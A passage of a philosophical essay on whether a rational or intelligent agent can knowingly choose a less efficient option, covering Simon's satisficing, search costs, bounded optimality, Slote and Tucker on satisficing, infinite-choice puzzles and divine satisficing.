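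The weak point is step 3. A father may put his daughter's safety above everything else and still work out what he would gain by neglecting her. He can make the comparison without treating neglect as something he might do. The charge of arbitrariness also seems to apply to Piper's own position. She wants us to judge maximising by a separate standard, rational consistency, but someone who didn't already care about consistency would hardly be moved by hearing that not caring about it was inconsistent.

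A more direct defence is to deny that maximising is an end at all. A judge who gives a prize to the tallest sunflower doesn't have to measure the rule "tallest wins" alongside the flowers. Likewise, maximising could be the standard for assessing how an agent has balanced its ends, rather than one of those ends. Piper allows that maximising may serve as a criterion for identifying and evaluating rational action from the outside. She also doesn't object to people sometimes aiming to maximise, so long as they don't treat it as an absolute final end.

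The defence answers the charge of inconsistency but does little for the conceptual claim. An agent that falls short of an outside standard isn't contradicting itself, since meeting that standard was never one of its ends. But whether any agent can fall short depends on how the people applying the standard decide what the agent wants. If they infer Sylvester's priorities from whatever he does next, he will always meet the standard, and so would the twitching robot. If they instead settle his priorities beforehand, from what he says, plans and regrets, he falls short whenever he cancels a patient to finish a poem.

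## Does limited thinking power excuse an agent from optimising?

Sylvester knew which of his two careers he had ranked higher, but most people who settle for less than the best can say that finding the best would have taken too long. A woman selling her car accepts a reasonable bid to avoid another month of showing it to strangers. If she is deliberately choosing inefficiency, then every agent with limited time does so daily, and the argument that such choices are incoherent is wrong. A defender of the argument will reply that she was using her time efficiently. This reply is plausible but surprisingly hard to make precise.

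### Simon's case for "good enough"

Economists traditionally modelled people as "economic man", who knows his options, has a stable ranking of their results and can calculate which option gets him highest up that ranking. As Herbert Simon (1955) pointed out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, this requires him to value every possible outcome, rank them all consistently, and know which outcome each option leads to, or at least how probable each one is. Nothing can happen that he hadn't thought of. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in situations of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious might be better at it than the conscious mind. He wanted a standard of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have, and called this "bounded rationality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded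 Rationality*, the term now covers a wide range of theories.

Satisficing is the best-known part of Simon's proposal. In his example, a man selling his house has an aspiration level of $15,000. He classes prices as satisfactory or unsatisfactory by whether they reach that level, rather than giving each price its own value, and takes the first satisfactory offer. A chess player can similarly look for a move that leads to a clearly won position, without asking whether another move wins faster. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side can go in about 10²⁴ ways, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

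Offers often come one at a time, and a seller has to accept or reject each before he sees the next, so a seller who takes $16,000 has not been offered $25,000. This was Simon's answer to the objection that, although both prices are satisfactory, any sensible seller would rather have $25,000.

The aspiration level also changes with experience. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a seller who starts by demanding $40,000 will eventually sell. A more persistent seller might keep his price and look for new options, perhaps by advertising in another town. Piper objected that standards which can drop will make almost any result satisfactory. This would be a serious problem if the seller set his level after seeing each offer, but he sets it beforehand. On any given day, then, some offers are too low, and he fails by his own standard if he accepts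 one.

Simon followed this with a 1956 paper on the environments in which organisms choose. He concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not generally optimise. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose reconstruction of the 1956 model of an animal looking for food, illustrates how much vision and fairly direct movement help when food is rare. How well a simple rule works therefore depends partly on the agent's environment.

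### When "good enough" is the best

Many economists think satisficing is just optimising with the cost of searching included. To see why, suppose the woman selling her car gets one bid at a time, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for 10,000 rand. Getting another bid costs her *c* in advertising and lost evenings. She plans to accept the first bid above some threshold *r* and needs to choose *r*.

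Imagine that she has a bid of exactly *r*. The next bid will beat it with probability 1 − *r*, and when it does, it will beat it by (1 − *r*)/2 on average. One more look is therefore worth (1 − *r*) × (1 − *r*)/2, and she should keep looking as long as this is more than the look costs. The best threshold is the point at which the two are equal:

(1 − *r*)²/2 = *c*

If a look costs 200 rand, *c* is 0.02 and *r* is 0.8, so she should take the first bid above 8,000 rand. The table gives the results for cheaper looks.

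| Cost of a look | Threshold | Average number of bids seen | Average price accepted | Average left after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 rand | 8,000 | 5 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| 50 rand | 9,000 | 10 | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| 2 rand | 9,800 | 50 | 9,900 | 9,800 |

She looks like a satisficer, because she takes the first bid above a fixed level and never finds out what the next would have been. But no other policy leaves her with more money on average, so she is also maximising. The defender can therefore answer the original example by saying that she had a reason to stop, and that stopping was efficient once we count the cost of going on.

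Simon included a version of this calculation in an appendix. In it, a seller's best acceptance price on any day equals what he can expect to get by waiting and setting his later prices optimally. Simon then pointed out that the seller can't work this out without almost complete information about the chances of different offers on all future days. A seller without that information will start high, watch what people offer and adjust. He may end up close to the best price without calculating it. Simon conceded that we could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if we knew the cost of finding each new option, but his central claim was that the agent generally doesn't know it.

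In his Nobel lecture, Simon described two ways to satisfice. An agent can find the best solution to a simplified model of the world, or a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one. Simon thought neither was better in general. The equation above solves a simplified model, since real bids are not spread evenly between two known limits.

The table also suggests that this excuse gets weaker as an agent becomes more capable. If intelligence makes new bids cheaper to get, the best threshold rises towards the maximum, and an agent that can get a new bid for 2 rand has little reason to accept 8,000. If new bids were free, there would be no best threshold, because raising any threshold below 10,000 rand would improve it, and an agent that held out for exactly 10,000 might wait for ever.

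More thinking power doesn't always make the best option easy to find. Simon estimated that each further move in chess multiplies the number of possible continuations by about 30. A computer a thousand times faster can examine only about two more moves, one by each player, if it checks every continuation. A capable agent may also take on harder problems, as strong chess players do when they choose strong opponents. Very intelligent agents will probably still need to stop searching before they find the best option, although they'll have less excuse for doing so in easy cases.

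### Deciding how to decide

The car seller's calculation leaves out the effort of calculating. Estimating how bids vary and solving an equation might take an evening she could have spent finding a buyer. If we include that effort, we return to Mongin's regress, in which every comparison of methods also takes effort.

The statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem in 1967 with a bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things the bettor already knows, so expected utility theory requires him to bet as if he had worked it out, even if the calculation would cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without creating a paradox.

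Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, wrote the regress as a sequence of problems. *P* is the original problem, such as what price to accept. *F*(*P*) also takes into account the resources used in thinking about *P*, *F*²(*P*) adds those used in thinking about *F*(*P*), and so on. Conlisk saw no reason to expect that such sequences would often converge, or that any limit would describe a problem that a decision maker faces.

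Economists had tried to stop at *F*(*P*). William Baumol and Richard Quandt wrote in 1964 of an "optimally imperfect decision", in which a person keeps refining a calculation until the next refinement would cost as much as it was expected to bring in. Conlisk asked why somebody who can't find the optimum for *P* should be able to find it for *F*(*P*), which will often be more complicated. The person might learn the right amount of effort by trial and error, but only if they faced a long series of similar problems, all difficult enough to be worth thinking about and all needing the same amount of thought. Even then they might not learn. Conlisk still advised economists to study only *P* and *F*(*P*), because asking how much effort to put into deciding how much effort to put in seemed too convoluted to be useful. He concluded that some process other than optimising, such as learning, has to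 end the regress.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, is more optimistic. In his example, a man can take $100 or gamble on a 500-digit number. The gamble pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The man knows the number and what "prime" means, so in one sense he has all the information he needs, but he can't tell whether it is prime. He also has more than these two options, since he could use a calculator. If he doesn't know whether the calculator can do it, he could buy a book of algorithms, but he may be unsure about the book as well.

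Lipman asks whether a set of options can already contain every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about those same options. He builds the set in stages, starting with the two actions, then adding procedures for choosing between them, then procedures for choosing between those procedures, and so on. The finite stages are not always enough, because the agent can then form new options that combine computations from infinitely many of them. Lipman therefore continues into transfinite stages, which come after all the finite ones, and proves that the process eventually stops adding options. The finite stages are enough if each computation has only finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many aspects of the agent's uncertainty, and the agent can take only a limited number of steps.

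The man with the 500-digit number doesn't have to go through any of this. Lipman says the economist constructs the sequence to find a suitable model, and the agent then picks whatever looks best to him. This makes Lipman's result compatible with most of what Conlisk wrote. An economist can consistently describe someone as choosing the option that looks best to them, even when the options include thinking further. But the person may badly misjudge those options, so they haven't necessarily found the best amount of thinking to do.

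Lipman also writes that, once we have described the agent's perceptions, "we must assume that he chooses what he perceives to be best for him", but the argument about inefficiency needs to prove this. He reasons that only whim could explain why someone would see the best action and take another, and that we can't hope to predict behaviour based purely on whim. The assumption is reasonable for an economist who wants predictions. But the smoker who lights another cigarette while thinking he'd do better to stop is not acting on a whim, and a theorist's need for predictable agents doesn't show that all agents are predictable.

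For the car seller, the regress matters less than it seems to. If a look costs 200 rand and she guesses a threshold of 7,000 instead of calculating the correct 8,000, she ends up with about 7,833 rand on average. She loses 167 rand by guessing, which is less than the price of one more look. If the calculation would take as much trouble as finding another buyer, she should guess. Mongin's condition for a harmless regress was that the recommended decision stops changing from some level upwards, but in a case like this, slight further changes would hardly matter.

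But we know that only because we have done the calculation. The seller has to rely on her experience or on what other sellers have told her. This is a problem for step 5 of the argument, which says that a choice made for a reason is efficient for the agent's end. She has a good reason to stop thinking, but she can't show that she stopped at the best moment, and trying to find out would have taken more time and effort. Thorstad treats the regress together with the puzzle of rational deliberation that ends in an irrational act. The two problems are easier to distinguish if we judge her thinking separately from her sale, since a sensible amount of thought can still lead to a poor price.

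### Optimising over programs

Computer scientists face the same regress when they build machines, and some have moved the optimising elsewhere. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) starts from the failure of earlier standards. A chess program that eventually finds the right move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and so lose on time.

The statistician I. J. Good had proposed a better standard in 1971, type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A chess program with a minute to think would meet this standard by examining the positions that lead it to the best move it could have found in that minute. But working out which positions those are may take far longer than a minute. Russell and Subramanian conclude that this problem can't be solved for one decision at a time. A program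 can justify its choice of what to think about only as part of a general way of working that does well over many decisions.

They therefore compare whole programs. Let *M* be a machine, *E* the set of environments it might face and *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) the average value of what happens when *M* runs program *l* there. The bounded-optimal program is

*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all the programs *l* that *M* can run.

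A bounded-optimal program is the one that gives the best results on a given machine in a given set of environments. Such a program always exists for a machine with finite memory, because only finitely many programs fit on it. This is an advantage over perfect rationality, which usually requires behaviour that no program can produce in time.

Their main example is a machine that reads the address on each letter and sends it to a bin before the next letter arrives. To show how timing matters, they give a machine three procedures. The quickest takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2 on average, the next takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the best takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Running only the best procedure is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, because it has a 30% chance of finishing in time. Running only the 5-second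 procedure is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running all three from quickest to slowest is also worth 0.25, and no other sequence is worth more. If the deadline always came at exactly 10 seconds, the machine should run the 7-second procedure.

The mail sorter does none of this arithmetic. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, as part of the designer's problem. An agent's design might include a copy of it but doesn't have to. A sorter that runs the 5-second procedure on every letter may be the best anyone could build from that hardware, even though it doesn't represent efficiency, compare procedures or try to save time.

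The same can be true of people. A nurse who follows a good protocol for deciding which patients to see first may do better than one who reasons about each case from scratch, and she needn't be trying to optimise anything. Whoever wrote the protocol may have done the optimising, or the hospital may have arrived at the protocol through years of small corrections. This weakens the argument that an intelligent agent must aim at maximal efficiency, because an agent can be as effective as its hardware allows without having that aim.

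The regress remains, since the designer has to decide how long to look for a better program. Russell and Subramanian prove that they can construct bounded-optimal programs for some simple machines, but they have not yet found the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer. The designer has an advantage over the agent, because the designer searches once and the program may then sort millions of letters. The distinction between designer and agent is less clear when an agent can rewrite its own program.

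### Is thinking less a cost or a benefit?

People use simple rules all the time, and psychologists disagree about why this often works. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, a 2026 survey, reports that the economist Roy Radner distinguished two kinds of model in a 2000 paper. One kind keeps ordinary optimisation but also accounts for the resources used in observation, memory and computation, and the other departs from optimisation more radically.

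Resource-rational analysis, developed by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths among others, is close to the first kind. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), it explicitly includes a penalty for thinking in the agent's utility function. Behaviour that looks like a mistake may then be the best use of limited mental resources. Suppose a quiz contestant's chance of answering correctly is 60% after one second, 80% after two, 90% after three and 95% after four, and each second is as bad for her as a seven-point drop in that chance. Subtracting seven points per second gives net scores of 53, 66, 69 and 67, so she should answer after three seconds even though a fourth would make her more accurate.

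*Pause before action* (2025) simulated this trade-off. With no penalty for thinking, the benefit rose more and more slowly with time but never fell. With a penalty that grew steadily with time, the net benefit peaked and then declined. The simulation shows how the theory works but provides little evidence that people follow it, because a steadily growing penalty will eventually overtake any benefit that levels off.

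*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) is a better test. It uses a large collection of online games and a chess engine to estimate how much a player would gain by thinking longer about a position. Players' thinking times reflected both this benefit, in a way linked to their expertise, and the disadvantage of using up time. Without an independent estimate, a theorist could make any pause look optimal by assuming a suitable penalty for thinking. Conlisk complained that economists often do this, painting the bullseye around wherever the arrow lands. The engine's estimates don't depend on how long the player thought, so the players could have failed the test.

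Gerd Gigerenzer, in his theory of ecological rationality, rejects the assumption that simple rules are a compromise. He holds that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, which *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) describes as rules for where to search, when to stop and how to decide. People who use a heuristic deliberately ignore some of the information. Someone who has heard of Milan but not of Modena can correctly guess that Milan is bigger, because people tend to hear more about large cities. The rule depends on that tendency and would fail in a country where villages were better known than cities.

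Ignoring information can improve a decision even when thinking takes no time or effort. Suppose an estate agent has records of 20 sales and wants to predict the price of the next house. A formula that gives a weight to each of 15 features can fit those 20 prices very closely, but much of that fit will come from accidents, such as one rich buyer who happened to like a house with a green door. A rule that uses only floor area will fit the old sales less closely but may predict the next one better. With 20,000 sales, the complicated formula would probably be more accurate.

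Florian Artinger and Gigerenzer studied how 628 used-car dealers set their prices and found that 97% used some form of satisficing. Most dealers started in the middle of the range for comparable cars and cut the price by about 3% if a car hadn't sold after 24 days, while 19% started low and left the price alone. For each additional competitor, dealers waited about 3% less time before cutting the price. The rule also explains why two nearly identical cars at the same dealer may have quite different prices, since one has been there longer and has already had a price cut. These findings are good evidence that dealers adapt a simple rule to local conditions, although they don't by themselves show whether a dealer who calculated would earn more.

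*Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) sides with Gigerenzer and argues that writers in finance and computing have wrongly equated bounded rationality with maximising expected utility. It argues that such accounts can't explain cases in which knowing less leads to better decisions. But *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) claims to derive a heuristic of this kind, "take-the-best", as an optimal policy. Take-the-best compares two options on the most reliable clue and moves on to the next clue only if the first doesn't separate them. The paper argues that when an agent is very uncertain about how reliable its clues are, using more of them eventually gives a worse result on the paper's chosen measure, so the best policy is to stop early. It presents this as a complement to resource-rational analysis, because the reason to stop has nothing to do with saving computation.

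The derivation may be correct, but it shows only that take-the-best is the optimal answer to a certain mathematical problem. People can use the rule without having solved that problem. Gigerenzer's view doesn't give us an example of deliberately chosen inefficiency either. The estate agent who looks only at floor area gets better predictions for less work, so she hasn't given up anything. But her success does undermine the idea that more intelligent agents must always calculate more.

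### When the better option is already in view

Bounded rationality excuses an agent from looking for the best option or working out which option is best. Conlisk illustrates this with the economists' claim that nobody would leave a $20 note lying on the pavement. If the note is hidden in one of hundreds of cracks, and finding it means solving a string of logical clues, a sensible person may walk past. It would be unfair to call that irrational, so the normative claim has to concern options the agent knows about or could find with little effort. The excuse doesn't apply if the note is lying on top of the pavement.

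Theories of bounded rationality themselves assume that their agents will take a better option when they can identify it with almost no effort. If two offers above Simon's acceptance price arrive on the same day, his house seller takes the higher one. When the deadline comes, Russell and Subramanian's machine uses the answer from the best procedure it has completed. These behaviours are extra assumptions that don't follow from limited thinking power, but they are natural ones, since comparing two prices, for example, takes almost no effort.

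In intermediate cases, an agent knows her options but not which is better. Someone with brochures for two pension plans might need a weekend to compare them, and she can reasonably toss a coin instead. Once a friend who has done the sums tells her that one plan pays more for the same contributions and has no disadvantages, she can't say that she lacked the time to find out. If she still signs up for the other plan, any defence of her choice has to rest on something other than the effort of thinking.

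## Can it be rational to decline a better option that costs nothing?

Someone who signs up for a pension plan she knows is worse than another on offer can't justify her choice by the effort of searching for a better one. The philosopher Michael Slote has suggested a different defence, that the plan may be good enough for her.

### A snack and a house

Slote argued for this kind of satisficing in a 1984 paper and in his 1989 book *Beyond Optimizing*. In his lectures *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote (1985) describes an afternoon at the office. You had a good lunch and are neither hungry nor full. There is a fridge of free snacks next to your desk, and you know you would enjoy one. You aren't on a diet, too busy, or worried about spoiling your dinner. You still don't take one, because you are fine as you are.

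His other main case adapts Simon's house seller so that search costs can't explain the choice. A buyer has made a firm offer within the range the seller considers good. The buyer thinks the seller is out of town and doesn't expect an answer for three or four days. The estate agent points out that the seller can wait at no risk, and that a better offer may come in. The seller accepts at once because he has no interest in getting more than a good price. He isn't anxious about losing the sale, doesn't find business unpleasant, and isn't so rich that more money would mean nothing to him.

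Slote claims that people like this knowingly take what is less good for them and are not irrational to do so. He means less good overall, not just less money or pleasure. His moderate person would choose great wealth over poverty, and other things being equal she prefers what is better for her, but beyond a certain point she has enough. Slote doesn't claim that maximisers are irrational.

A defender of the argument about inefficiency will say that the seller must prefer a quick sale to a chance of more money, so he is satisfying his preferences as fully as possible. Slote thinks this confuses what a person most wants with what is best for that person. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade wants to save his friends more than he wants to live, but it would be absurd to say he was pursuing his own greatest good. Slote grants that psychologists may one day discover a hidden motive behind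 every act of moderation, but he sees no reason to assume one in advance.

This is a good answer to people who think that rational agents always seek their own well-being. It works less well against the argument about inefficiency, because that argument concerns all of an agent's ends. The soldier isn't choosing inefficiency, because he has an end that matters more to him than his own life. The seller is a problem for the normative claim only if the seller cares about the extra money, has no competing end, and still turns down the chance of it.

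### Pettit's objection

In a reply to Slote's 1984 paper, Philip Pettit argued that someone who declines a freely available better option has a reason to choose what he chooses, since it is good enough, but no reason to choose it *in preference to* the better option. Ranking the better option higher gives him a reason to take it. If nothing counts in favour of the lesser option over the better one, his choice is irrational.

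Slote answers that rational people often choose an option without having a reason to prefer it. He remembers reading that Arthur Balfour, a British prime minister, once spent twenty minutes trying to decide which of two staircases to take up to a party. Balfour should have just picked one. But neither staircase was better, so Pettit can agree that it is fine to pick without a reason for preferring one option when the reasons are equal, and still object to doing so when they aren't.

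Slote also answers that the moderate person has a reason to prefer moderate wealth, namely that great wealth is much more than she needs. This reason won't appeal to a maximiser, just as reasons for helping others won't appeal to an egoist. That seems right, but it helps the defender of the argument, because if she counts having more than she needs against great wealth, she is weighing two considerations and choosing the option that does better on balance.

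Slote comes close to saying this himself when he defends her against the charge of weakness of will. He says she believes she has done the best thing, even though another choice would have left her better off. This distinguishes her from a smoker who lights a cigarette against his own judgement, but it also means that she hasn't turned down the action she ranks highest.

Chris Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* distinguishes two kinds of people who knowingly take less than the best. Mary wants as much of some good as she can get but takes less because of something else, such as another person's rights. Tucker calls her a "motivated submaximizer". Suzy is a satisficer in his strict sense. She aims at a good enough amount purely for its own sake, so she takes less than she could. Tucker thinks nearly all published defences of satisficing, including Slote's, actually defend motivated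 submaximizers like Mary.

Slote's treatment of a simpler case supports this reading. Two philosophers asked him whether a moderate seller should turn down a firm $90,000 when somebody else is offering a firm $80,000. Slote said certainly not. Striving for a higher price can look like "grubbing", but accepting one already on offer isn't grubby, and the seller may need the extra $10,000 one day. Slote doesn't say that refusing the $90,000 would be irrational, but he doesn't defend it either, although this is the case in which the seller most clearly gives up nothing by taking the better option.

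### One goal and a whole life

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, explains why satisficing is often sensible, but does not defend refusing a better option that costs nothing. People have many goals, and the narrower ones often serve broader ones. A man might improve his wardrobe to get a promotion, which he wants for the sake of his career, which is part of making his life go well. Schmidtz calls the best result in one area of life a local optimum and the best result for life as a whole a global optimum. Seeking the best possible wardrobe takes time and money from other goals, so a person who wants the best life overall will often settle for clothes that are good enough. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one with at least 85% of them. He bought the first house he looked at, which had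 85%.

This defence works only if satisficing in one area leaves more time or money for others. If someone has already ranked the alternatives and can have any of them, Schmidtz finds it hard to see the point of choosing a worse one. Michael Byron, Schmidtz and two other contributors to *Satisficing and Maximizing*, an essay collection Byron edited, all hold that satisficing can be rational only for the sake of a global optimum, according to a review in Metapsychology.

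Byron also argues that satisficing is incoherent. If my end is to make my life go as well as possible, and I choose a means that I know serves this end less well than another, I frustrate my end. Tucker agrees, but points out that his satisficer has a different end. If she wants a life with at least 9 million units of well-being, a life with exactly 9 million gives her what she wants, and so would one with 9 million and one.

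Tucker's reply avoids the incoherence, but it also means she hasn't chosen inefficiently, because the two lives serve her end equally well. Schmidtz distinguishes moderation, which concerns how much a person wants, from satisficing, which is a way of pursuing what they want. A person with modest wants may still be a maximiser. The office worker who leaves the fridge shut could easily be one if her only aim that afternoon is to be comfortable.

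### Who has to prove what?

Ben Bradley raises a different objection in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), aimed at a moral theory on which an act is right if its consequences are good enough. He argues that every version of this theory permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose that a lifeboat crew will rescue ten people if nobody interferes, and that rescuing eight would be good enough. Under the theory, a man who tampers with the boat so that it can carry only eight does nothing wrong, which is an appalling result.

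A similar case involves self-interest. A man's aunt has arranged to send him 90,000 rand tomorrow, and he can phone her bank to have the amount reduced to 80,000. If 80,000 is good enough, and it is rational to take a good enough sum when a larger one is available, then making the call seems rational. It would harm nobody else (we can suppose his aunt will never miss the money), but it is very hard to understand why he would do it. Leaving a fridge shut seems more natural, perhaps because it requires no action.

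Tucker replies that critics of satisficing assume a reason to take the better option always makes it inappropriate to decline, unless something else counts against taking it. Some reasons do work like this. For example, the pain of an operation makes it irrational to have one unless there is some benefit, such as saving the patient's life. But Tucker thinks there may also be merely justifying reasons, which make a choice acceptable without making the alternatives unacceptable. He proposes that benefits give us the stronger kind of reason until we are well off, and only the weaker kind after that. On this view, Pettit is right that the seller has a reason to try for a better price, but wrong to conclude that the seller is irrational if he doesn't.

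Shelly Kagan, a critic of satisficing, finds it "hard to imagine" how a reason could be merely justifying. Tucker calls this the most impressive argument against such reasons in the satisficing literature, but he is clearly unpersuaded. He doesn't claim to have shown that declining a better option that costs nothing can be rational, and he thinks there are currently no good arguments on either side.

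The defender of the normative claim bears the burden of proof because he says that choosing inefficiency is *always* irrational, and Slote needs only one blameless case to refute him. The defender can't simply assume that reasons to choose something better than good enough require that choice rather than merely justify it, because that is the conclusion he has to prove.

But there is some evidence for the normative claim. Suppose a woman can take one of two envelopes, and knows that the only difference is that one contains 500 rand and the other 600. She would like the extra 100 rand and has no objection to it, but she takes the 500. She can say that 500 was enough, but 600 was enough too, so this doesn't explain her choice. Most of us would think that she was being silly or hadn't told us everything. Slote's cases are more persuasive partly because we can easily imagine a further motive,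 such as wanting to stop thinking about the house. The normative claim is therefore plausible for cases as simple as the envelopes, although nobody seems to have proved it even for them.

### When every option has a better one

The choices discussed so far each had a best option, but some choices have none. Suppose you may name any whole number *n*, starting from 1, and will receive 1 − 1/*n* points, and that large numbers take no more effort to name than small ones. Naming 10 gets you 0.9 points and naming 100 gets you 0.99. Naming *n* + 1 instead of *n* always gets you a further 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)) points, which is tiny for large numbers but never zero. Whatever number you name, you could have named a better one with no more effort.

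No amount of intelligence would let you follow the rule "take the best" here, because the rule requires an option at least as good as every other, and there isn't one. A superintelligent player might name a far larger number than we would, but it would still know that the next number was better. Choosing at random wouldn't help either. Any lottery over the whole numbers gives an average of less than 1 point, so some single number always beats it.

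Suppose a player who wants only points says "a million", knowing that a million and one would have been better. She has made no mistake, and a million serves no other end of hers. This description contains no contradiction, so it is a counterexample to the conceptual claim that such an agent can't be coherently described. She has a reason to name some number, since otherwise she gets nothing, but no reason to name a million rather than a million and one. Her choice is therefore inefficient even though she had a reason to choose, contrary to the assumption in step 5 of the argument that a choice made for a reason is efficient for the agent's end.

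The defender can restrict both claims to choices that have a best option, as *Optimization and Beyond* already does for the normative claim. This restriction is reasonable, but with it the argument no longer shows that an intelligent agent never knowingly passes over a better means.

Roy Sorensen thinks the player is irrational whatever she picks, because any choice is irrational when there is no best option. Tucker reports that many other philosophers find it obvious that you can rationally pick some arbitrarily high level. Sorensen's view has the odd consequence that someone could force you to be irrational just by offering you this game. The player could follow a more modest rule, such as getting within 0.001 of the upper limit of 1, which she can do by picking any number above 1,000. But she might wonder why she didn't choose a smaller margin. The rule also doesn't apply if there is no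 upper limit, as when a genie offers you any finite amount of well-being you like.

However, these cases give Slote little support. The player wants as many points as she can get and would take the best option if there were one, whereas Slote's seller wouldn't.

### Always waiting for something better

In the number game, any large number gives a good result. But when choices come one after another, continuing to wait for something better can lead to a much worse result. John Pollock (1983) imagined an immortal who owns a bottle of wine that improves forever. Whenever he thinks of opening it, he would do better to wait. But if he always waits, he never drinks it, which is worse than opening it on the first day. He should drink it at some point when it is very good, even though it would be better still a day later.

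Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes a similar trap in a gambling game. A player starts with $2 and can quit with his winnings at any point or flip a coin. Suppose that heads triples his winnings, while tails on the *k*th flip ends the game, wipes out his winnings and costs him a further *k* dollars. On the first turn, he can keep his $2, or flip once and then quit, which gives him an average of

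½ × $6 − ½ × $1 = $2.50.

Suppose a player in a coin-flipping game can quit at any time but loses everything on tails. If the player has $6 on the second turn, flipping again is worth $8 on average. Flipping once more always looks better than quitting, but a player who keeps doing so is certain to get tails eventually and lose everything. Resolving to quit after ten heads would be much better than never quitting, although resolving to quit after eleven would have a higher average payoff. Casper suggests that even very capable AI systems might have stable weaknesses of this kind, which would rarely show up outside situations designed to exploit them.

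Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) describe a case called Satan's apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, finishing within a minute. Eve enjoys every slice. If she eats only finitely many, nothing bad happens, but if she eats infinitely many, God expels her from Eden. Whatever she does about the other slices, she is better off eating the one in front of her, since a single slice can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. But if she follows this reasoning every time, she will eat them all and be expelled.

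Eve would do far better if she could commit in advance to stopping after, say, a thousand slices. There is still no best number to stop at, because one more slice would always be slightly better. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that if Eve can't commit, she suffers because she lacks that ability, not because she is irrational.

### A creator with no best world

Philosophers of religion have debated the same problem about God. Leibniz held that a perfect being would create the best possible world. Robert Adams denied this in 1972, even assuming there is a best world. He argued that God doesn't wrong the creatures in a less good world by creating them, since they might not have existed in a better one. He also argued that making lesser beings can be an act of grace. In *If god didn't satisfice, we could still exist*, Repetti (2016) describes our lives, on this view, as an undeserved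 gift. Adams's God, like Tucker's Mary, declines an available better option but has a further reason for doing so.

The question is harder if, for every world God could create, there is a better one. In his overview of the debate, Kirk Lougheed describes an argument for atheism based on this possibility. According to this argument, God could have done better whatever world he creates, so his work is morally surpassable, which a perfect being's work could not be.

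Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder replied in 1994 with the story of a creator who rules out the worlds that aren't good enough and then uses a random device to choose among the rest. They argued that another creator who got a better world from the same kind of device would be luckier but not morally better. William Rowe answered that the first creator still had to decide which worlds were good enough. He argued that a creator with a higher minimum standard would be morally better, and that there is no highest standard.

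The random device has a mathematical problem too. If there are infinitely many worlds, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, an ordinary probability distribution can't give each the same chance. The chances must add up to 1, but equal chances would add up to more than 1 if each were above zero, and to zero if each were zero. The device therefore has to make some worlds more likely than others, so a critic can ask why the creator didn't build one that made better worlds more likely.

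Rowe may be right that no creator in this position is unsurpassable, but it doesn't follow that any of them has acted wrongly or irrationally. It would be unfair to criticise someone for missing the highest standard when there isn't one. The player who says "a million" can admit that she had a better choice and still deny that she was foolish, because there would have been a better choice whatever she said.

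Kraay (2013), in *Can God Satisfice?*, argues that several replies to arguments for atheism rely on the idea that God may settle for a good enough result. He later said that no one had established that this idea is coherent and proper. Tucker, in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, answered that these replies need only motivated submaximisation. Kraay (2021), in *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?*, notes that he and Tucker agree about divine satisficing but disagree about whether the replies depend on it.

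### Do real agents ever face this?

One objection to all these cases is that real agents never meet the infinities they require. Nobody is immortal or can name an arbitrarily large number. If you have one minute to write your number on a card, you can legibly write only finitely many things, and one of them names the largest number, so there is a best answer. More generally, if an agent has finitely many options and can rank them all without going round in a circle, some option will be at least as good as every other. A casino with limited money has to stop tripling the winnings at some point, and the player can work backwards from the last flip.

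Limiting how valuable an outcome can be doesn't guarantee a best option. In the number game, scores can get as close to 1 point as you like but never reach it, so no answer is best. Something similar might happen outside philosophy if time is continuous. A man who wants to reach a shop as late as possible before it closes at noon has no best time to arrive, since there is always a later moment before noon. But he can't control his arrival to a trillionth of a second and wouldn't care about the difference, so this is hardly a practical problem.

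The objection is a good one when the normative claim is about actual people and machines. They will rarely, if ever, face an endless series of better options, so restricting the claim to choices with a best option loses little in practice. But the objection doesn't defend the unrestricted conceptual claim, because we can describe without contradiction an imaginary player who has unlimited numbers to choose from and deliberately chooses inefficiently.

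A finite agent could still choose badly by treating its future as infinite. A mortal owner of the wine who plans as though he will live for ever will keep postponing the drink and die with the bottle unopened. Casper similarly argues that a machine that maximises expected utility and models its future as infinite might give up any amount of resources for a gamble with an infinite expected payoff.

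## What if the agent's values cannot be put on one scale?

An agent with finitely many options is guaranteed to have a best one only if it can rank them all, and people often can't. A city councillor may be unable to say whether a new library would be better than a new clinic. If this is a fact about her values and not confusion, there may be no best option for her to find, however intelligent she is.

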